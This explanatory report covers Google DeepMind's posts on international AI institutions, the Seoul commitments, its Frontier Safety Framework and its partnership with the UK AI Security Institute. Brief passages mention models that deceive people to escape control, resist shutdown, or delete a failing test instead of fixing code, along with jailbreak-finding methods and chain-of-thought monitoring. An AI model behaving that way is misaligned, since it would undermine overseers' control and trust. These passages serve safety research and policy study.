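# The Google DeepMind blog on global AI governance institutions and AI summits

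## The July 2023 post and the four international institutions it proposed

Google DeepMind is Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory. Google created it in April 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London company it had owned since 2014, with its own research team, Google Brain. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, runs it. The laboratory uses its blog mostly to announce models and research results, but since 2023 it has also used it to say how the world should govern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

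Governments took up the subject at AI summits held at Bletchley Park in England (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). Several also set up public institutes to test frontier models, including the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.

Much of this activity is voluntary. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that UK AISI tests models because developers agree to it; no statute obliges them. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, legally requires a company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. Breaking a pledge has much lighter consequences than breaking a law. UNESCO's member states, for example, faced none for not working with the agency to apply its 2021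 recommendation on AI ethics. All 193 had adopted it, but Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, report that fewer than a quarter had since worked with UNESCO on it.

### The case for international bodies

By mid-2023 many people wanted a new international organisation for AI, including UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The Institute for Law & AI's literature review, *International AI Institutions*, covers forty-nine such proposals. Most were for an AI equivalent of an existing body.

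On 11 July 2023, Google DeepMind published *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, a blog post introducing a longer paper. Lewis Ho, a governance researcher at the laboratory, granted that comparisons with aviation or nuclear bodies can be a useful start, but warned that AI will be unlike either technology (Ho, 2023). Ho suggested instead settling first which benefits and risks need international management, then which functions that management requires, and then which organisations could perform them.

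*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) begins with access to AI's benefits. Many societies that could gain most from AI lack the computing power, internet access or trained people to use it, and companies may have little reason to build for them. Conflicting national rules add to the problem, because a developer may refuse to export to a country whose regulation seems unsuitable.

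Risks cross borders too. A system that speeds up drug discovery can also reinvent dangerous chemicals, and one that writes code can help build cyberweapons. People in one country can use a model from another, so a government that regulates its own developers well may still fail to protect its citizens. Governments that expect economic or military gains from AI may also regulate lightly for fear of falling behind, which gives their rivals a reason to do the same. The paper cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continues, many more actors will be able to build dangerous systems, and governments might then want to control inputs such as chips.

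From these needs Ho and colleagues derive eight functions. Four concern research and the spread of technology, and four concern rules and their enforcement. In a table they rate each function against four objectives, with a yes, a maybe or a no, and match the functions to possible institutions. Rearranged, the mapping looks like this:

| Function | Objectives rated "yes" | Objectives rated "maybe" | Possible institution |
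|---|---|---|---|
| *Research and diffusion* | | | |
| Conduct or support safety research | none | Safe development and use | AI Safety Project |
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Spreading benefits; safe development and use | none | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Develop frontier AI | none | Spreading benefits; safe development and use; geopolitical risk | Frontier AI Collaborative |
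| Distribute AI and enable access | Spreading benefits | Safe development and use; geopolitical risk | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| *Rules and enforcement* | | | |
| Set safety norms and standards | Harmonising regulation; safe development and use | none | Advanced AI Governance Organisation |
| Support implementation of standards | Harmonising regulation; safe development and use | none | Advanced AI Governance Organisation |
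| Monitor compliance | Geopolitical risk | Safe development and use | Advanced AI Governance Organisation, possibly |
| Control inputs (models, chips, data) | Geopolitical risk | Safe development and use | Left open in the text |

"International Institutions for Advanced AI" gives a firm "yes" for addressing geopolitical risk only to monitoring and the control of inputs, yet these are the functions it recommends least firmly. It presents monitoring as a possibility and does not list control of inputs among the Governance Organisation's tasks, although the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were already controlling inputs by restricting sales of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China.

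### The four institutions

The Commission on Frontier AI would do for AI roughly what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. It would bring experts together to assess the evidence and give governments a shared account of opportunities and risks. This would be harder for AI. For a recent IPCC assessment, 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was thin in 2023. Experts disagreed even about whether AI could cause human extinction. Ho and colleagues suggest that a Commission could hold conferences and publish research agendas to encourage the missing research. Access to data may be another obstacle. The Institute for Law & AI cites the argument that researchers who study digital technologies, unlike climate scientists, often cannot get the data they need.

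Politics is another obstacle. If states nominate the experts, as they do for the IPCC, they may push for conclusions that suit them, and AI has no mature discipline like climate science to help experts resist the pressure. Broad membership would make the Commission more legitimate but would also make agreement harder to reach. The authors call the objective worthwhile "in most circumstances", but they doubt that a broadly representative Commission could build consensus and suggest that less formal scientific panels might keep up better. Interest in the idea continued into 2024. Robert Trager, one of the eleven authors, was a core contributor to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), and Google DeepMind itself urged an IPCC-like body in May 2024.

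The Advanced AI Governance Organisation, a more demanding proposal, would set international safety standards for the most advanced models and help countries apply them. Its precedents include the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards for fighting money laundering. Its inspections would be modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

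How closely should such a body watch its members? Ho and colleagues describe a range:

- Under self-reporting, the least intrusive option, states report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. Developers might also register their large training runs.
- FATF and ICAO go further and examine whether a country has adopted good rules. In some cases such bodies also check whether the country enforces them.
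- At the intrusive end, inspectors would detect and visit large data centres, which the authors call "partly analogous to IAEA safeguards".

Agreement gets harder with each step. States worry that rivals will cheat in secret and that foreign inspectors will learn too much. For instance, negotiators failed to agree on verification for the Biological Weapons Convention.

States would also need a reason to join. Many countries outside FATF follow its standards because they see an advantage in it, and states close their airspace to flights from places without ICAO certification. Members of an AI body could likewise refuse imports of AI from uncertified countries, or reserve access to models and computing power for countries that take part. International standard-setting would still be slow, and it would be hard to decide which systems need international rules when billions of people already use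 AI of some kind. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" concludes that the Organisation "may be valuable" if AI poses accident and misuse risks on a global scale and countries cannot protect themselves by technical means alone.

The Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that buys, adapts or builds AI systems for people the market serves badly. One model is Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for vaccination in low-income countries. The Collaborative could also have a more political purpose, modeled on the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel for states that cannot buy it elsewhere. The Collaborative could offer safe and powerful AI models to states that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI.

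Ho and colleagues doubt both uses. Besides access, poor countries lack things like infrastructure, education and local firms that could use a model, so other development programmes might do more good. The political use is risky because a general-purpose system strong enough to protect against dangerous AI would itself be unusually dangerous in the wrong hands.

The AI Safety Project would be based on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion project. Unlike them, it would not have to be a collaboration between governments. It would recruit leading researchers and give them engineers, computing power and access to companies' models. Giving access is difficult because a researcher who can study a model closely may also be able to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The authors think this problem can be partly solved, since researchers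 can develop many safety tests through a company's ordinary interface, and those who study a model's internal workings need the weights but can often use an older model. The Project could also draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier systems, where they may do their best work and where safety expertise is needed. Joint appointments might help. The authors say it "remains to be seen" whether the Project would be the most effective way to make AI safer.

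### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model that can give a user with little biological training real help in making a dangerous pathogen. What could each body do?

Researchers at the AI Safety Project could design the test that reveals the capability and work on training methods that remove it. They would need the company's cooperation throughout and could not stop the company from releasing the model.

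The Commission could assess how much such models add to what a determined person can already do, and which safeguards work. Governments that distrust the company, or one another, would then have a shared assessment on which to base their arguments. If the Commission followed the IPCC's practice of informing policy without prescribing it, it could not tell governments how to respond. A more capable model might also be on sale before the experts had finished.

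The Governance Organisation could turn the finding into a standard that requires testing for this capability before release, protecting the weights and restricting access. It could also help countries with few specialists apply that standard. Under the most intrusive kind of monitoring, its inspectors might discover an undeclared training run, but they could not learn the model's capabilities in biology by visiting a data centre. If the company's home country had not joined, the Organisation would have to rely on its members to keep the product out of their markets.

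The Collaborative could give vaccine researchers in poorer countries a version of the model that lacks the dangerous knowledge, or give a few of them supervised use of the full version. It would have to be very careful with the full version, because that is the one both defenders and attackers would want. If a thief copied the weights and published them, none of the four bodies could get them back. Governments could still try to limit access to chips, a kind of measure that Ho and colleagues leave for the longer term.

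### The post and the paper compared

The blog post is about a tenth of the paper's length, and the cuts make it milder. It omits the control of inputs, the inspection of data centres and the danger that politics will distort the Commission's work. On monitoring, Ho writes only that institutions might check compliance with standards. The paper includes a blunt warning that diverting safety researchers from frontier labs may not be worthwhile, but in the post Ho just advises considering which research suits collaborations and which suits companies. Ho also cites the public sector's limited capacity on frontier AI, an obstacle that is not among the Governance Organisation's difficulties in the paper.

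Length explains some of these changes, since the paper's executive summary mentions control of inputs only in its table. But that short summary includes both the worry about politics and the blunt warning about researchers. Ho (2023) includes both too, in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, also titled *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, that appeared six weeks after the post, so the author had not changed position. The changes are not necessarily self-serving, however, because the warning about researchers is an argument for leaving them in the companies.

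The paper is an exploration by a mixed group of researchers, and only loosely a company position. Three of the eleven authors, Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and Allan Dafoe, worked at Google DeepMind. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto was also a contractor there. The other six, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, gave only academic or research affiliations. In the acknowledgements, the authors thank Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of rival Anthropic. They write "nor do we argue that our institutional grouping is the most promising", and they leave open whether existing organisations could take on the roles. However, a notice on the OECD's AI policy website, *DeepMind*, credits the paper to DeepMind alone and appears under the heading "Business".

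### Objections and replies

One objection is that a company should not help design its own overseer. McKay asked in *Google DeepMind, OpenAI, and Leading Academics Propose International Institutions* how bodies with industry members would handle conflicts of interest and prevent rich countries and large technology companies from dominating. This danger is usually called regulatory capture, which Wei, Ezell and colleagues define in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* as industry co-opting regulation so that private welfare comes before public welfare. Roberts and colleagues think an IAEA for AI would be at higher risk of capture than the IAEA was, because technology companies have strong commercial reasons to shape the rules. The concern persists in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), which describes the influence of AI companies as a growing threat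 to the rule of law.

The best reply is that regulators need knowledge the companies have. Wei and colleagues themselves call industry participation an important part of the policy process. A regulator can also take advice and money from companies without giving them a vote. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the paper's outside authors, had separately proposed such a body. According to the Institute for Law & AI, her plan would have AI companies fund the body without conditions, and the body could order changes to a model or halt the model's use.

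The joint paper proposes nothing so firm. Ho and colleagues want a buffer between the Commission's experts and governments but propose none between the experts and companies, which the critics rightly see as a gap. They also allow that the Governance Organisation might monitor compliance "in association with industry groups".

Other criticism concerns the analogies. Two weeks before the post, Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, complained that comparing AI to nuclear weapons and climate change was distorting the debate about regulation. According to an essay that the think tank CIRSD published that summer, Chowdhury and Altman favoured an IAEA for AI, while several nuclear experts opposed it.

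Roberts and colleagues give reasons for doubt. People disagree about what AI policy covers and what counts as harm, and AI lacks the physical bottlenecks that nuclear materials have. Even the IAEA, founded in 1957, gained substantive powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

The claim that AI lacks bottlenecks is weaker than it looks, at least for training frontier models. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that only ASML makes the lithography machines that advanced chips require, and that three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) raises a harder objection to an "IAEA for AI". Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, and they need not be as capable as the people they inspect. An AI model's capabilities can't be counted in a comparable way, so the new body might copy the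 IAEA's form but lack the physical evidence that makes nuclear inspection work.

A comparison can still be useful where the technologies differ, because it can show what will not work, as Hatz (2025) found in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works. The IAEA may also be a better model than its critics allow. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), most assessments rate it a success at monitoring and at building consensus on safeguards. Ho and colleagues use the IAEA sparingly, mainly for data-centre inspection and the fuel bank. The objection about capabilities does weaken the case for inspection, but it does not apply to the Commission or the Safety Project. Writers on AI governance still use the same models. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), for example, draws on both the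 IAEA and the IPCC.

Roberts and colleagues would rather strengthen existing organisations than create new ones, because each new one risks dividing authority further, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024) observed that the search for a single institutional solution had faded within a year. Ho and colleagues disagree with this less than it seems, because they never asked for a single body and allow existing ones to do the work. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) still described coordination as "limited and uneven", even with a new UN forum about to begin.

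The paper gives little detail on enforcement. Ansari counts it among the proposals that depend on technology that is not yet reliable enough, such as chips that meter their own computation and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. On-chip metering might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. This criticism is fair for the strictest monitoring, but self-reporting and reviews of national rules don't need such technology.

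Later writers have added much of the detail. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals with measures such as on-site inspectors and chip registries, and conclude that small hidden facilities are the weak point. Satellites reliably find sites above ten megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

Trager, with other co-authors, has proposed a way to enforce standards that relies less on inspectors. In their plan, which the Institute for Law & AI summarises, an organisation would certify whole jurisdictions. States would put up trade barriers against any jurisdiction that was uncertified or used AI from an uncertified one. Governments would do the enforcing, much as they do in the nuclear case, where *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that states, not the IAEA, apply export controls. The scheme needs the largest markets to take part. Ho and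 colleagues expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be "highly difficult", and trade barriers between the United States and China would hardly be easier to agree on.

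## The Bletchley and Seoul summit posts, and whether the promises were kept

In September 2023 the British government asked leading AI companies to explain, before the summit at Bletchley Park, what they were doing about safety. Google DeepMind posted its reply on its blog on 27 October, the week before the summit. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, published the same day, announced a list of practices that ministers hoped companies would adopt. One was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company decides in advance which risks it will watch for and how dangerous a model must become before the company slows or pauses work.

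### The October 2023 post

Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) answers questions about seven areas of safety practice, from securing model weights to labelling AI-generated images. Much of it describes things the company already did, such as paying outsiders who report security flaws. The newer part is a process that the company was still "exploring", which would sort frontier models into categories of risk and recommend safeguards for each category:

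- Before training, staff would give the planned model a category by comparing its expected performance with that of similar models they had already assessed. They would leave a margin for error.
- During training, they would check that the model was not doing much better than they had predicted. Models in some categories would need safeguards at this stage.
- After training, they would apply the safeguards that went with the original category. A team that wanted to relax them could take the model to an expert committee, which would look at test results and other evidence.

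For riskier categories, the safeguards might include strict information security and a record of where the company had deployed the model, so that the company could withdraw it. Under this scheme, a model keeps its safeguards until someone produces evidence for loosening them, so they stay in place even if the tests miss a dangerous ability.

That was a sensible precaution, because the company did not fully trust its tests. It was building tests for four dangerous capabilities: biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and manipulation, and autonomous replication and adaptation (a model's ability to copy and sustain itself without human help). But it warned that evaluations "should not be relied on as a failsafe". Capabilities can rise quickly, and developers sometimes discover them long after releasing a model. A test also loses value once developers aim for a good score. Deciding how much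 danger is acceptable is also a value judgement, which the company thought should be made "in a legitimate way".

The post also quoted Google's 2018 AI Principles, including a list of things Google would not build, such as weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

### What Google DeepMind asked of the Seoul summit

Google DeepMind published Tom Lue's *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* on 20 May 2024, the day before the summit opened. Lue (2024) credited Bletchley with a joint declaration, new national safety institutes and an international scientific report on advanced AI. If the report proved successful, Lue wanted it to become permanent, "loosely modeled" on the IPCC. This proposal is close to the 2023 paper's Commission on Frontier AI.

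Lue also wanted the summits to keep a "unique focus" on frontier safety, to avoid duplicating other international work. Lue suggested that governments could agree at Seoul on a roadmap for standardising safety tests. Without one, each country might develop its own regime, and the patchwork could harm both safety and innovation. Lue called for shared frameworks for managing risk and offered the company's new Frontier Safety Framework as a contribution.

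A single set of tests would be convenient for a company that sells its models worldwide, but it would also let governments compare results. In the post, Google DeepMind asks governments for a lot and promises little in return, mainly to submit research to the scientific report and to keep improving the Framework. The company made firmer promises a day later.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies included Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Samsung, France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported.

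The commitments are voluntary. Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. The strongest commitment is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold.

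The other commitments are looser. Companies choose their own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate". They must be open about how they carry out the commitments, but may withhold sensitive commercial information if disclosing it would do disproportionate harm. They must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments help to assess their models, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. Signatories promise to report publicly on what their models can do, but the text sets no deadline for reporting after a release.

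### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind had published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) on 17 May, four days before the announcement, so it met the deadline nine months early. The Framework relies on Critical Capability Levels. To set one, staff work out the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then identify the minimum abilities it would need to do so. One level in the first version was the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat.

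"Early warning" tests are supposed to alert the company before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. The company then draws up a response plan that includes security measures to protect the weights from theft and deployment measures, such as filters and monitoring, to stop users from using that ability.

Under the October 2023 scheme, a model's category determined its safeguards, which stayed in place until a committee relaxed them. In the Framework, the special safeguards mostly depend on a test finding something. The early alert provides a margin of safety, but the company was now relying more on evaluations, which it had said were not a failsafe.

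Version 2.0 appeared on 4 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. According to Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025), it added ways to deal with deceptive models that might trick people into giving up control. In September 2025 version 3.0 followed. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, explained that it covered harmful manipulation and models that might resist attempts to change them or shut them down. The current version is 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The first and latest versions handle the main Seoul requirements like this:

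| Seoul requirement | Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Set thresholds for severe risk | Levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research | Levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber attacks, manipulation, and machine-learning research; lower "tracked" levels for some risks |
| Assess risks before release and, as appropriate, during training | Aims to test at every sixfold rise in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning | Full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and again after important changes |
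| Say what happens if safeguards fall short | Put development or deployment on hold, or add protocols | Release only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk; no stated pause in development |
| Explain the role of outsiders | Exploring when to alert authorities and how to involve independent experts | May involve outsiders "where appropriate"; aims to tell governments about unmitigated, material risks to public safety |

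Some of these changes are improvements. The lower levels trigger a response before a risk becomes severe, and version 3.1 recommends stronger protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Version 3.0 added the first level specifically for manipulation, one of the four capabilities in the October 2023 post.

The missing pause is more worrying. Version 1.0 said that development might stop, although it also let the company "implement additional protocols" instead. Under version 3.1, the company can keep developing a model with a dangerous misuse capability without any deployment safeguards. The model does need adequate security, but security can count as adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. It is hard to find an equivalent here of the Seoul promise not to develop a model at all.

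Rivals' models can also affect Google's decision to release its own. Suppose a new model could help criminals attack hospitals' computers, and its safeguards sometimes fail. If another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google may judge that its own release adds little risk and go ahead. This reasoning has some merit, because holding the model back would protect few people. But the Seoul thresholds are supposed to mark risks that are intolerable even if a competitor has already taken them. If every company uses its rivals' releases to justify its own, they will all end up following the standard of the least careful one.

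The thresholds have also become harder to check, although the Seoul text states that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached one. In 2024 the company illustrated its first level for machine-learning research with a threefold increase in the pace of algorithmic progress. The nearest level in version 3.1 refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research centre GovAI, calls the update a meaningful improvement but criticises the company for separating "significant" from "severe" harm from biological and chemical weapons without explaining the difference. It also finds the new governance section thin because the section does not identify who can block a release.

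### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, it claimed that the model beat rivals by "meaningful margins" but did not publish a safety report with it. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) argued that the omission also broke a promise Google made at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on major new models more powerful than the existing state of the art.

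Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the release was "experimental" and that a report would come with the full launch. But TIME found that days earlier, Google had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. On 16 April, 22 days after the release, the company published a model card, a document that describes a model and its tests. The card had only a brief section on safety. A longer version on 28 April reported significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. It mentioned outside testers without naming them.

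On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis from 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now has 63 signatories, accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust". It asked the company to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to identify the government agencies and other outsiders who tested each release and say when they did so.

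In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), a spokesperson said that the company was fulfilling its Seoul commitments and that UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5. The company admitted to TIME that it had given UK AISI the model only after releasing it publicly.

Critics of the late report have a better case that Google broke its White House promise than that it broke the Seoul commitments, which set no date. Signatories at Seoul promised to assess risks before deployment, but Google says it ran its own tests in time, and the text requires outside tests only "as appropriate". Even the campaigners at PauseAI, in their background paper *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, allege only that Google violated "the spirit" of this part of the commitments.

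Their case is much stronger on the duty to explain how governments take part in testing. In April, Fortune asked Google directly whether UK AISI had tested the model, and Google did not answer. It confirmed UK AISI's involvement only in August, five months after the release. The text has no deadline for this explanation either, but Google was plainly not explaining the government's role when it left Fortune's question unanswered.

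Since then the company has addressed some of the complaint. Version 3.1 of the Framework defines an external deployment as any release outside Google, and normally requires a full capability assessment before the first one. Low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, are exempt, but an "experimental" release to the whole public would not be. In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) also named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode on its blog as outside testers. The Framework still has no timetable for publishing safety reports.

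Other AI companies had also been late with safety reports. When the letter appeared, xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July, and OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group had chosen Google because it was close by, in London.

### What outside assessors found

Google DeepMind has done better than many signatories on the simplest promise, which was to publish a framework. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found just after the deadline that most of the original sixteen had failed to meet every part of the promise. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) noted that eight of the twenty signatories had not, including all three Chinese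 companies.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the quality of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. Only four companies, not including Google DeepMind, got any credit for having a senior executive in charge of risk.

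These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades a wider range of practices. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Google DeepMind a C-, with a score of 1.76. A year later, DeepMind got a C and a score of 2.01, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Although DeepMind's score rose slightly, the institute found that the largest companies had weakened key commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

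Some of these promises now have legal force. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, and Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. In the European Union, companies can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that also requires a framework. These rules make the wording more important, and they also give companies a reason to write vaguely, because a vague promise is harder to break.

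### The weapons and surveillance pledges

On 4 February 2025, the day version 2.0 of the Framework came out, Google removed from its AI Principles the list of applications it would not pursue, including its pledges on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, defended the new principles in a blog post, arguing that democracies should lead AI development amid global competition.

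Google DeepMind had offered the list as evidence of responsible conduct when the British government asked, and the list was removed just over fifteen months later. The removal did not violate the Seoul commitments, which do not mention weapons, and Google had not promised the government that the list was permanent. Other companies also moved toward military uses. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) flagged this shift across the industry, naming Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

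### The summits after Seoul

Lue hoped for summits devoted to frontier safety, but that focus did not last beyond Seoul. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, described a turn to "boosterism". Sixty-one countries signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused. Money went to causes other than frontier safety, including $400 million for Current AI, a public-interest AI initiative.

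India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later. Eighty-eight countries signed up to its outcome, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026). The Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* (2026) welcomed the wider circle of participants and described the summit series as moving "from safety, to action, to impact". Safety was still on the agenda. In an interview reposted by Infinity Compliance as *Owen Larter of Google DeepMind*, Larter was encouraged by the attention in New Delhi to standard ways of testing models. But he also described different approaches in the EU, the US government and individual American states, which sounds similar to the patchwork Lue had warned about.

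A wider summit gives countries that are affected by frontier models but don't build them more reason to attend than a meeting about a handful of foreign companies would. But a host can change the subject each year. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder promises and power gaps in global AI summits* criticizes the series for having no central secretariat and no transparent way of choosing hosts, which makes it hard to follow up on what an earlier summit agreed.

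*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the Oxford Martin School, proposes splitting the summits into two tracks, so that a growing public event does not crowd out work on frontier AI. It also proposes adding technical meetings and a more durable secretariat. Three of its fourteen authors, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and Yoshua Bengio, also co-wrote the 2023 paper on international institutions. An earlier version, from January 2025, had already recommended two tracks, on the grounds that no other forum dealt specifically with frontier systems. The case is stronger now that the United Nations has its own Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where countries can discuss AI more broadly.

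## The partnerships with the UK AI Security Institute and other governments

Google DeepMind has also made agreements with individual governments. Its closest relationship is with UK AISI, which it has worked with since the institute opened in November 2023.

UK AISI is a directorate of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), not an independent regulator. Its staff measure what frontier models can do, try to break their safeguards and study ways to reduce the risks. In one set of tests, they put seven models into simulated computer networks to see how far each could get in a long cyberattack. They have also published an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks, inputs that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests.

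The institute tests models before and after release and helps developers fix the weaknesses it finds, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. By December 2025 it had evaluated more than thirty models but had shared most of the results only within government and with the companies, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The first results it published, in May 2024, came from models already publicly available.

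### The two agreements of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 Google DeepMind and the British government announced two memorandums of understanding (MoUs), which are written statements of shared intent.

The narrower MoU, with UK AISI, covers research. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, presented it on the company's blog as a move beyond testing into "more foundational" work. They wrote that the company would share its models, data and ideas, and that the two organisations would publish together. AISI's own announcement, *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, mentions sharing data and ideas but not models.

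The wider MoU, DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), is between DSIT and Google. Demis Hassabis signed it with Liz Kendall, the technology secretary. Most of it is not about safety. Google agreed to explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments and to try to build a version of Gemini, its main family of AI models, around England's national curriculum. British scientists would get priority access to research tools such as AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA.

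In the section on security, Google DeepMind promises UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models. It also agrees to exchange information about economic effects, new security risks and signs that AI progress is accelerating.

The MoU does not define "priority technical access". It could mean several weeks with an unreleased model whose safeguards Google has switched off, so that testers can see everything the model can do. It could also mean early access to the finished product, which would tell testers much less about the model's hidden abilities. The MoU lasts 36 months, until about the end of 2028. It is voluntary and not legally binding, so DSIT could not go to court to enforce the more generous meaning.

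### What they planned to study

Isaac and Larter listed three areas of joint research, starting with how to monitor a model's written reasoning. Many models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a model asked to fix faulty code writes that it will delete the failing test instead, a person or another program reading this can step in before the model acts. The method works only if the text reflects how the model reaches its decisions, and future models may reason in ways that are harder to read. Researchers from Google DeepMind, UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere had already written a paper on the subject in 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety*.

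Another area is "socioaffective misalignment", in which a model harms a user's wellbeing while following instructions correctly. For example, a lonely person might ask a chatbot to keep them company every evening and always take their side. The chatbot does so, and the person gradually stops seeing friends. An ordinary safety test could easily miss this, because no single answer is dangerous.

The remaining area is the effect of AI on work. The researchers planned to simulate real tasks, have experts score them, and sort them by features such as complexity to help predict long-term changes in the labour market.

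UK AISI's announcement leaves out the research on wellbeing. The omission may not mean much, because the institute called the two topics it listed "initial" areas. *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government* (Kahn, 2025) also reported that both the government and the company had named all three topics.

### What the access has produced

UK AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release, as the company admitted during the dispute over that model. But when Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025) said the company had "provided early access to bodies like the UK AISI". The launch came three weeks before the MoUs, so the promise of priority access may have confirmed an existing practice.

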